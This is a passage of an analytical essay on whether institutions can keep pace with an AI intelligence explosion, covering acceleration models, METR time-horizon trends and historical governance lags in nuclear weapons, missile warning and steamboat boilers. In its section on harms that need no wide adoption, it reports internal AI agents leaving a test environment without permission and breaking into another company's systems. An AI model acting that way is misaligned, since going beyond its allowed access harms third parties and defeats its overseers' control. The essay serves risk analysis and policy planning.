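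It was lucky that Arkhipov was on board, and an intelligence explosion would involve a series of such decisions. Suppose a company gets each one right 95% of the time and a single mistake is fatal. Its chance of surviving ten decisions is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Most real mistakes are not fatal, but somebody has to notice them and have the power to correct them. A company is badly placed to do this alone if its own judgement caused the mistake.

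Amodei runs a company that might find itself in this position, and he doesn't think voluntary action will be enough. A company that held back could not make its rivals do the same, and he thinks governments will have to set some rules that bind everyone. A company with an enormous lead could slow down without any rival catching up, but outsiders might then be unable to stop it if it went wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. In a middle case, a company might have a lead of a few months and use it well, but someone else would have to take over the problem when the lead ran out.

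Employees are one of the checks on a company today. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They add that researchers would lose most of this influence once AI had automated their work. Whether a company made good decisions would then depend on its leaders and on the board or owners who could replace them. Because a board is an institution, the objection does not refute premise 3, but it does mean that fewer institutions would bear the responsibility. It also makes the rules for choosing and removing a company's leaders much more important.

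### How doubts multiply

The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each of them add up quickly. For this calculation, the "may" in premise 1 has to become "will", since a great many things may happen. Suppose that someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all five are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or 33%. At 90% each it would be 59%, and at 60% each it would be less than 8%. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has good estimates for most of the premises.

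The premises are not independent. If AI research does compress years of progress into months, institutions are more likely to be inadequate and will have less time to catch up. It is therefore better to ask how likely each premise is if the previous ones are true. Someone who gives the first premise a probability of 80%, and each of the four later ones 90% given those before it, should give all five together a probability of 0.8 × 0.9^4, or about 52%.

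Dependence between the premises can also lower the chance that all five are true. The AI that speeds up research might help officials draft rules and inspect companies, so the conditions that make premise 1 true could make premise 5 false. If we know only that each premise has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% if the premises are always all true or all false together, and zero if each premise is false in a different fifth of the possible cases, so that one is always false.

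A figure of 33% would not be the probability of a catastrophe, either. Weak institutions could avoid one by luck, and AI progress slow enough to make premise 1 false could still cause serious harm that institutions failed to prevent.

### When a modest probability is enough

Whether 33% justifies preparation depends on what the preparation costs and how much it helps. On a simple expected-value view, it is worth preparing when

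p × d × L > C.

Here p is the probability that the five premises are true, L is the expected loss if they are true and nobody has prepared, d is the fraction of that loss that preparation would prevent, and C is the cost of preparing. If p is 33% and preparation prevents a tenth of the loss, the loss has to be about 30 times the cost to justify preparing. If p is 5%, it has to be 200 times the cost.

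Cheap measures pass this test easily. Chan and colleagues' recommendations include reporting rules for AI companies and emergency plans for governments. If there is a serious chance of losing control of an army, or of the AI systems themselves, the expected loss is surely more than 200 times what those measures would cost. Waiting for proof is also risky, because legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up.

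Drastic measures are harder to justify. A long halt to AI research would delay cures and other benefits, so C would be very large. The formula also becomes unreliable at the extremes, where a large enough loss would seem to justify almost any sacrifice to avoid a tiny risk. Amodei rejects the attitude that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, and points out that in practice it leads to a backlash. He prefers limited rules now, with stronger ones if the evidence of danger becomes more concrete. This is reasonable as long as the evidence arrives early enough for governments to act on it, which it might not if premise 1 is true.

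Preparation could also make things worse, in which case d would be negative. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. That would help create the concentration of power the government was supposed to prevent.

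## How fast AI may move and how fast institutions respond

Premise 1 is that automated AI research may compress years of AI progress into months. Progress at the hypothetical company with 1,000 researchers could speed up or slow down, depending on how quickly research got harder as the easy ideas ran out. Economists who study innovation describe the same problem with an equation that gives an exact condition for progress to accelerate.

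### The condition for acceleration

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a developer gets out of a fixed amount of computing power, and let E stand for the amount of research labour. The equation is

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β).

The number λ measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the workforce doubles the pace of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a workforce of constant size progresses half as fast once the software is twice as good.

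Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with kA, where k is a constant, gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises whenever A rises, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, stays steady if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

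Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which uses historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. At present, better software doubles the efficiency of training roughly every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would therefore take

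4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth at the current pace would take about five weeks. The 17 months start when AI has taken over all the research, which has not happened yet.

Most of the acceleration comes late. On the same numbers, the first four doublings take a little over a year, and by then progress is about three times as fast as at the start. The remaining five take less than five months. A government that waited for unmistakable evidence might get it only a few months before the pace reached ten times today's.

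### How much weight the estimates can bear

The 90% intervals around the three central estimates are very wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, so the data can't rule out that progress in those subfields would fade.

The average λ of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. The estimate is high possibly because Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published in a field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. Even if r is right, the size of λ matters, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If both were half as large, r would stay the same but the nearly tenfold speed-up would take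 about 32 months.

Chan and colleagues list several other possible errors, some of which would make the estimates of r too high and others too low. Developers were rapidly adding computing power during the years the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical figures suggest. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r. Economists have also tested these equations on fields that grow by a few per cent a year, much more slowly than AI would improve in an intelligence explosion.

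So the published estimates make acceleration a serious possibility, perhaps the likelier one, but nobody should quote the 17 months as a forecast.

### Computers, data and the tasks AI can't do

Diminishing returns are already part of r. Chan and colleagues name three other frictions that are missing from the simple equation: limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time regardless of the number of researchers.

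AI systems that do AI research need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms alone wouldn't remove this constraint, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Developers can sometimes predict the results of a large run from small ones, but nobody has shown how far this works.

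In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who coauthored Chan and colleagues' paper, discusses METR's assessment of Anthropic. The company's progress roughly doubled in speed although its computing power was growing no faster than before. Some economists expect more labour to achieve little unless growth in computing power also speeds up, and Davidson thinks the doubling rules out strong versions of that view. A shortage of computing power could still arise later. Some algorithms also work only at larger scales, so progress might slow if training runs stopped growing. Davidson therefore considers an intelligence explosion only moderately more likely than before and concludes that it "still could go either way".

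This reasoning depends on the doubling being real, and METR's estimate of it is fragile. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report, as Mowshowitz complains. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got around this by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research better than biology, because an AI system can quickly test a change to its own code, while a biologist may have to wait for cells to grow.

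The effect of tasks that AI can't do is easiest to see with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a share p of some work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI did 90% of AI research 100 times as fast as people do, the whole process would be only about nine times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't make it more than ten times as fast, because people would still have to do the other tenth. People are clearly still needed for some tasks. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve in hours or days.

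But Amdahl's law treats p, the share of work that AI speeds up, as fixed. If p rises from 90% to 99%, the maximum overall speedup rises from tenfold to a hundredfold, so the pace of progress depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. They concede that nobody has data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

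### Why each round takes time

Taken literally, the equation has the absurd consequence that infinitely many doublings fit into about 19 months (4.5 / (1 − 0.76)), because each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, and attributes the problem to the equation's treatment of improvement as continuous. A developer has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time.

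If every round of self-improvement takes the same time, only a finite number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so total growth by that date is finite too. Growth could become infinite by then only if the rounds got shorter quickly enough. Infinitely many rounds would fit into two years if they took a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, halving each time, but if they took a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could shrink the time per round towards zero.

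Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord considers it quite plausible that progress will speed up while AI shortens each round of improvement, settle at a very high but steady rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off as the software approaches a limit.

In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, but training runs can now take three months or more. For doublings to come that fast, a single new model would have to bring several at once, or the gains would have to come from changes that don't need a new training run, such as better tools for an existing model. Ord expects gains from such changes to run out quickly if developers change nothing else.

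Ord also uses r for a slightly different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Like λ/β, it equals 1 when λ = β. Both are about 1.39 on the average estimates, but they differ when β is far from 1.

None of this refutes premise 1, which requires a large acceleration, not an infinite one. A steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, and adds, "we can't handle that". Davidson doesn't argue for this claim, which depends on how quickly institutions respond.

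Ord's analysis is less encouraging about detecting an explosion early. Near the boundary, tiny differences in the growth pattern lead to very different futures, and measurements of AI ability are rough, so a few months of data can't prove that an explosion has started or rule one out. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier developers to report their generation times, which would at least show whether they were getting shorter.

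### How far AI moves while lawmakers work

If some measure of AI ability doubles every d months and an institution takes L months to respond, the measure goes through L/d doublings in the meantime and grows by a factor of

2^(L/d).

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. To calculate it, METR gives AI models tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model has a two-hour time horizon if it would probably succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate, if a law took 36 months to pass and enforce, the time horizon would double ten times in that period, growing to about 1,000 times its starting length.

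The result depends heavily on the doubling time, d. METR (2026) estimated d at around seven months for 2019 to 2025, and at that rate the same law would give only 35-fold growth.

| Time to respond | Growth if the measure doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 36 months | about 1,000 times | 35 times |
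| 51 months | about 18,000 times | about 160 times |

The last row uses the timetable of a real law, the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply in August 2025, about 51 months after the proposal. The seven-month doubling time applies to those years, so time horizons grew roughly 160-fold over that period.

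That figure makes the EU look slower than it was. The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during negotiations. Counting from November 2022, when ChatGPT made such models famous, the response took 33 months and the growth was about 26-fold. Any such calculation depends on the start date, and legislators can revise a bill as the technology changes. They can also write rules that will still cover the models of 2030, such as a duty to test every new model before release. A list of banned features may not cover them.

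Passing a law is only part of the delay. Measuring one model's time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR, and finding out what is happening inside a company takes longer. The models that METR thinks may have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold date from 15 July 2026, and METR published that view on 5 November. Anthropic may have heard it sooner, but the public learned of it a full doubling period after July 15, before any government had made a decision.

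If automated research made AI progress twice as fast, the doubling time d would fall to 1.8 months. There would then be twenty doublings instead of ten in the three years a law takes, which would square the growth factor from about a thousand to about a million. To keep the growth below tenfold, an institution would have to respond within six months.

### Why a time horizon doesn't measure danger

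A thousandfold rise from 27 hours would give a horizon of about 14 working years. Nobody has a set of 14-year tasks to test this on, and it is hard to say what such a horizon would mean for the risk of a catastrophe. So a thousandfold rise during the three years a law takes to come into effect would not show that AI had become a thousand times more dangerous.

The tests cover a narrow range of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon means doing what a new hire or freelancer could do in a day, which is less than an experienced employee could do, because the experienced employee knows far more about the job.

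METR's November update added tasks that require more judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results weaken the case for extending the 3.6-month trend to all AI research, since choosing what to test is an important part of it.

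The scale used to measure AI progress is partly a matter of choice. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the standard Elo rating and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, though both measures describe the same games. Time horizons have a similar problem, because a model that became perfectly reliable at the kind of task METR uses would have an infinite horizon but might still be bad at everything else.

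The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But even a 10% error compounds over ten doublings. With d up to 10% higher or lower, growth over the course of a three-year law would be anywhere from about 550 to 2,200 times. The horizons are less certain, and one plausible kind of error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

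Danger also depends on things that ability tests don't measure, such as who can use a model and what its developer lets it connect to. A company could make a model more dangerous overnight by giving it access to a power grid, without changing its time horizon. The lag formula is better read as a warning about how much the technology may have changed since lawmakers studied it.

### When decisions have to come faster

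The formula fits laws and regulations, but some decisions can't wait for either. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment, which compresses historical events, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of launching the nuclear torpedo. Three months pass between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, so governments have only that long to decide what to do about nuclear weapons.

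*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if everything in history sped up equally, events would turn out the same. The danger comes from technology speeding up while people don't. Fixed schedules also slow institutions down. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice. That rule exists for a good reason, but it wasn't designed for an emergency.

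The missile crisis is an imperfect model for an AI emergency, however, because it was a contest between two human governments, and Khrushchev needed time to think just as Kennedy did. Faster AI research would not by itself make a rival leader issue shorter ultimatums. Governments would be under real pressure to decide faster if the threat moved at the speed of software, as an AI system copying itself across the internet would, or if they believed that a rival's lead was growing every week. In a dispute over trade or territory, both sides could still take thirteen days, unless they had handed the decisions to AI.

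### The case that society sets the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of a technology that races ahead of a helpless society. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they object to treating AI as something like a separate species that acts on the world by itself. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

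The history of electricity supports them. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories saw little benefit until the 1920s. Many owners had simply replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took new buildings, new managers and a lot of trial and error.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast that transformation happens. Their main example is medicine. AI may well discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Amdahl's law applies here too. If a drug takes three years to discover and seven to test and approve, an AI that discovers it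 instantly shortens the process from ten years to seven.

They complain that many heads of AI companies hold a view that often ignores such obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics, they say, share this view and try to keep society safe mainly by slowing AI down. They are just as impatient with people who find an obstacle and stop there. Once we know that trials are the slow part, they argue, the next step is to ask whether computer simulations or better regulation could speed them up.

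If they are right, the lag formula needs a different doubling time, d. A health ministry needs to know how fast AI changes hospitals. If AI's effect on hospitals doubled every three years, it would grow twofold instead of a thousandfold during the three years needed to pass a law, and ordinary legislation might cope.

They also doubt that AI is as close to automating research as the test results suggest. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own first trials, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review, but at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower. METR's results on judgement tasks also fit this pattern. Still, the evidence concerns current models, and the three authors plan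 to repeat their trials as the models improve. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and want early warning of it.

Their view is less complacent than its name suggests, because they think adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They disagree with the preparedness argument mainly about how much time there is and where to focus effort.

### Harms that need no wide adoption

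Slow adoption protects society from a technology only if the technology has to spread before it can do harm. Recursive self-improvement doesn't have to spread first, because the first user of each new model is the company that built it. That company still has to change how its staff work, but changing the work of thousands of people is easier than changing a whole economy, and the company has strong reasons to move quickly. In five months of 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from almost nothing to about a quarter, far faster than factories adopted electricity.

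Loss of control can also start inside a developer, without any customer adopting the technology. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 of its internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests. The agents got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but as Chan and colleagues note, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. The bottlenecks in Kapoor and colleagues' argument would then slow the defence more than the attack. The attacker faces bottlenecks too, since making a virus in a laboratory takes skill and equipment that a chatbot can't supply. But if one group succeeds even once, defenders have to vaccinate millions of people.

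Computer security is less lopsided because attack and defence are both mostly digital, and AI could speed up both. But a hospital may still take weeks to install a fix that an AI wrote in minutes.

The normal-technology view is therefore strongest for jobs, medicine and education, where AI has to spread through millions of organisations and governments will probably have years to respond. It is weakest for pandemics, cyberattacks and events inside AI companies. Kapoor and colleagues would respond to these dangers by building resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For a pandemic, that would include vaccine factories and stocks of protective equipment, which are useful whoever designed the virus. But a government can't build a factory in five weeks, which is how long a year's worth of AI progress might take.

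## Nuclear weapons, steam boilers and leaded petrol: rules that came late

Governments have usually had far longer than five weeks to deal with a dangerous technology. With steamboat boilers, nuclear weapons and leaded petrol they had decades, and effective rules still came late. Slow procedures explain little of the delay, so faster ones would not have fixed most of what went wrong. This matters for premise 4, that institutions now fall below the standard they need.

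### Four dates

Moving the starting point of a governance lag can easily make it look longer or shorter, as with the EU's AI Act. Fixing four dates for each case makes this harder. The capability date is the year when people could first build or use the technology in a way that might do serious harm. The warning date is the year by which such harm had happened, or an expert had foreseen it and told people in power. The first-rule date is the year of the first binding rule, and the effect date is the year when rules began to change what people did.

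The governance lag is the time between a capability appearing and rules having an effect on it. The time from warning to first rule is a fairer test of institutions, since they can't regulate a harm before anyone notices it. A long gap between the first rule and an effect usually means the rule was weak or unenforced.

| Case | Capability | Warning | First rule | Effect | Years from warning to first rule | Years from first rule to effect | Governance lag in years |
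|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (international limits) | 1942 | 1944 | 1963 | 1970 | 19 | 7 | 28 |
| Steamboat boilers (US) | 1811 | 1816 | 1838 | 1853 | 22 | 15 | 42 |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1921 | 1924 | 1973 | 1976 | 49 | 3 | 55 |

The worldwide lag for leaded petrol is 100 years, because the last country to sell it stopped in 2021. Several of these dates are debatable, but moving one by a few years would not make any of the lags short.

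### The bomb and the Baruch Plan

On 2 December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and colleagues at the University of Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split more atoms. Their reactor could not explode like a bomb, but it was a major step towards building one. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more in August. Using 1945 instead of 1942 as the capability date shortens the lag from 28 years to 25.

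Well-placed people saw the danger before the bomb existed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August. Bohr warned of an arms race and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. In September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years.

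They were nearly right, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. But the government mostly believed a worse forecast. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked the industry and the uranium to build one soon, and many officials agreed with him.

In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced an ambitious plan, written largely by consultants who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants assumed that inspections alone couldn't stop a country from cheating, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run nuclear power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that nobody would gain a large head start if the arrangement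 collapsed. Part of the plan relied on the consultants' mistaken belief that nuclear fuel could be treated so that nobody could use it in weapons.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but left mining to private companies. He also wanted violators to face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no country could veto, possibly including atomic attack. The United States would give up its bombs only after a survey of Soviet resources.

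Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out the problem with this sequence. American ignorance of Soviet research and uranium was the Soviets' only bargaining leverage, and Baruch was asking them to give it up before the United States decided whether to proceed.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with an equally one-sided plan. Countries would destroy all their atomic bombs within three months of a treaty, each would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

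### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One was the order of the steps, because only one side had bombs and any sequence would have left one side exposed along the way. Another was inspection, because a system open enough to convince the Americans that there was no secret Soviet bomb would have given foreigners access that the Soviet leadership considered a mortal threat.

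Neither government wanted a deal enough to take those risks. Because American forces in Europe had shrunk, many American officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion. Stalin had committed to building his own bomb and thought he could catch up. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

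American policymaking was also a mess. Baruch chose advisers who were his friends but knew little about atomic energy, and he fought hardest over the veto. As his critics explained, the veto hardly mattered, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, even by declaring war. Scientists who might have examined the plan more closely spent much of 1946 campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy at home.

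They won that campaign in August 1946, when Congress put the American nuclear programme under a civilian commission, less than four years after the first chain reaction. Congress could settle the question for one country fairly quickly, but nobody had similar authority over both the United States and the Soviet Union.

Zaidi and Dafoe think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. They are cautious about drawing lessons from one case, particularly as historians know much less about the Soviet side. Their judgement is still convincing, because a wiser negotiator than Baruch would have faced the same Stalin and the same trouble with inspections. The main failure was in coordination, and the governments mainly lacked capacity, since they had no method of verification that both could accept. Imprudence made the failure worse, because most American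 officials expected to stay ahead in any arms race and neither government was frightened enough of where it might lead.

The number of nuclear weapons in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, at least a 500-fold increase, or one doubling every 16 months.

Zaidi and Dafoe list ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology, and most of them make an agreement look harder. Private companies lead the work, many countries already profit from it, and outsiders can't detect a training run the way they can a nuclear test. But the great powers know more about each other than they did in 1946. The largest difference may be that an AI agreement might have to come before anything comparable to Hiroshima has happened. Negotiators in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to that city, and they still failed to reach an agreement.

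### The first treaties

In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A 1959 treaty had already banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, but that required little sacrifice from anyone. The 1963 treaty was the first to make the leading nuclear powers give up something they had been doing.

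The Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections to distinguish them from earthquakes. Tests in the atmosphere are easier to police because they release radioactive debris that other countries can detect from outside. The treaty therefore needed almost no inspectors, which is a large part of why its negotiators succeeded where Baruch had failed. But France and China didn't join, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards.

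The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted international inspections of their nuclear material. The table dates the treaty's effect to 1970, which is generous because the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not limit existing arsenals. The number of warheads worldwide kept growing until the mid-1980s, and India, which never joined, tested a device in 1974.

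### Two false alarms

Treaties between countries do little about mistakes inside one of them. By the late 1970s the United States watched for Soviet missiles with satellites, which detected the heat of a launch, and radars, which tracked the missile. The joint US–Canadian command NORAD analysed the data and passed its results to other command posts. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less.

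On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and two other command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Its earlier collection, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), reports that ten fighter planes took off, as did the flying command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board.

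Software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow fed its data into the live warning system. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it. Newspapers, however, reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape.

The next serious alarm came on 3 June 1980. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated it for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

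Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then 200. Within two minutes, bomber crews were on their way to start their engines. NORAD staff saw nothing wrong because their screens got the information by a different route, and they could not see what they were sending to everyone else. A command plane in the Pacific took off. The alert ended after about half an hour.

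Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared and the crews started their engines again. Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted in a memo to President Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) that engineers had installed a fix between the two alarms and that it had failed to catch the second. He called the situation "very serious" and worried that after enough false alarms somebody might ignore a real one.

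Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was reportedly told by phone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from phoning Carter when he heard in another call that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. The story comes from a colleague's memoir, so the details may not be exact.

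Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. Duty officers realised within minutes that the data were false, because the numbers jumped about randomly and neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything. But Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis".

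According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought the circumstances had been lucky. Officers might have been less ready to dismiss the warning if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the time, or if the two countries had been in a tense confrontation. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm, and Pentagon officials could not promise reporters that an American alert would never set off a Soviet one. The absence of a nuclear war doesn't settle who was right. Hart and Goldwater have the better case on what happened in those minutes, but Sagan has the better case on how much it depended on conditions nobody controlled.

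False warnings of attack were routine. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 conferences, about two a week, to assess possible signs of an attack on North America. Four went to the next level, which brought in senior commanders. The frequent alarms gave staff plenty of practice, but Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought they led to complacency.

The government corrected some of these problems much faster than others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued new procedures for confirming warnings on 12 June, nine days after the first June alarm, according to a military history published by the National Security Archive. A separate centre for testing software opened less than eleven months after the 1979 alarm, because officials completed approvals in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. But GAO had called since 1978 for better electrical power at NORAD's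 headquarters, and GAO (1985) found that NORAD was still waiting for a backup supply seven years later. GAO blamed the wider computer programme's delays on divided management and on an order to use standard military computers that were not powerful enough.

The weakness here was mostly in the capacity to see and correct problems. The officers' judgement was good, and preparing the bombers was a sensible precaution that committed nobody to an attack. But the officers' judgement depended on a second source of information that the faulty chip couldn't affect. Governments have no such second source for automated AI research, where they depend on the developers' own figures.

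### Boilers and learning by accident

The first steamboat on the Mississippi and its tributaries began work in 1811, and by 1816 boiler explosions were killing people. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that explosions on American steamboats killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848. Unlike a nuclear war, a boiler explosion was a disaster that a country could suffer many times and learn from.

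Congress was slow to regulate steam boilers. An explosion in New York harbour in 1824 killed 13 people and led to a bill that did not pass. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60. Congress still passed no rule, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers exploded, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. The researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including one that water inside the boiler turned into explosive hydrogen.

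In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded just after leaving a stop near Cincinnati. *The Future Of An Explosion*, in Invention & Technology, quotes a witness who compared the blast to a gunpowder mine going off. About 150 people died, and within months Congress passed the first federal safety regulation.

The 1838 Act was weak. The U.S. Congress barred inspectors from having a stake in making engines or boilers but overlooked a more obvious conflict of interest. An inspector's only income was the five dollars the boat's owner paid for each inspection (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*). The law didn't specify what a safe boiler was, and a visual check without a pressure test was almost useless. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

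The second Act, in 1852, was much stronger. It created a government-funded federal inspection service. Inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and they could license engineers and pilots. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew couldn't tamper with it.

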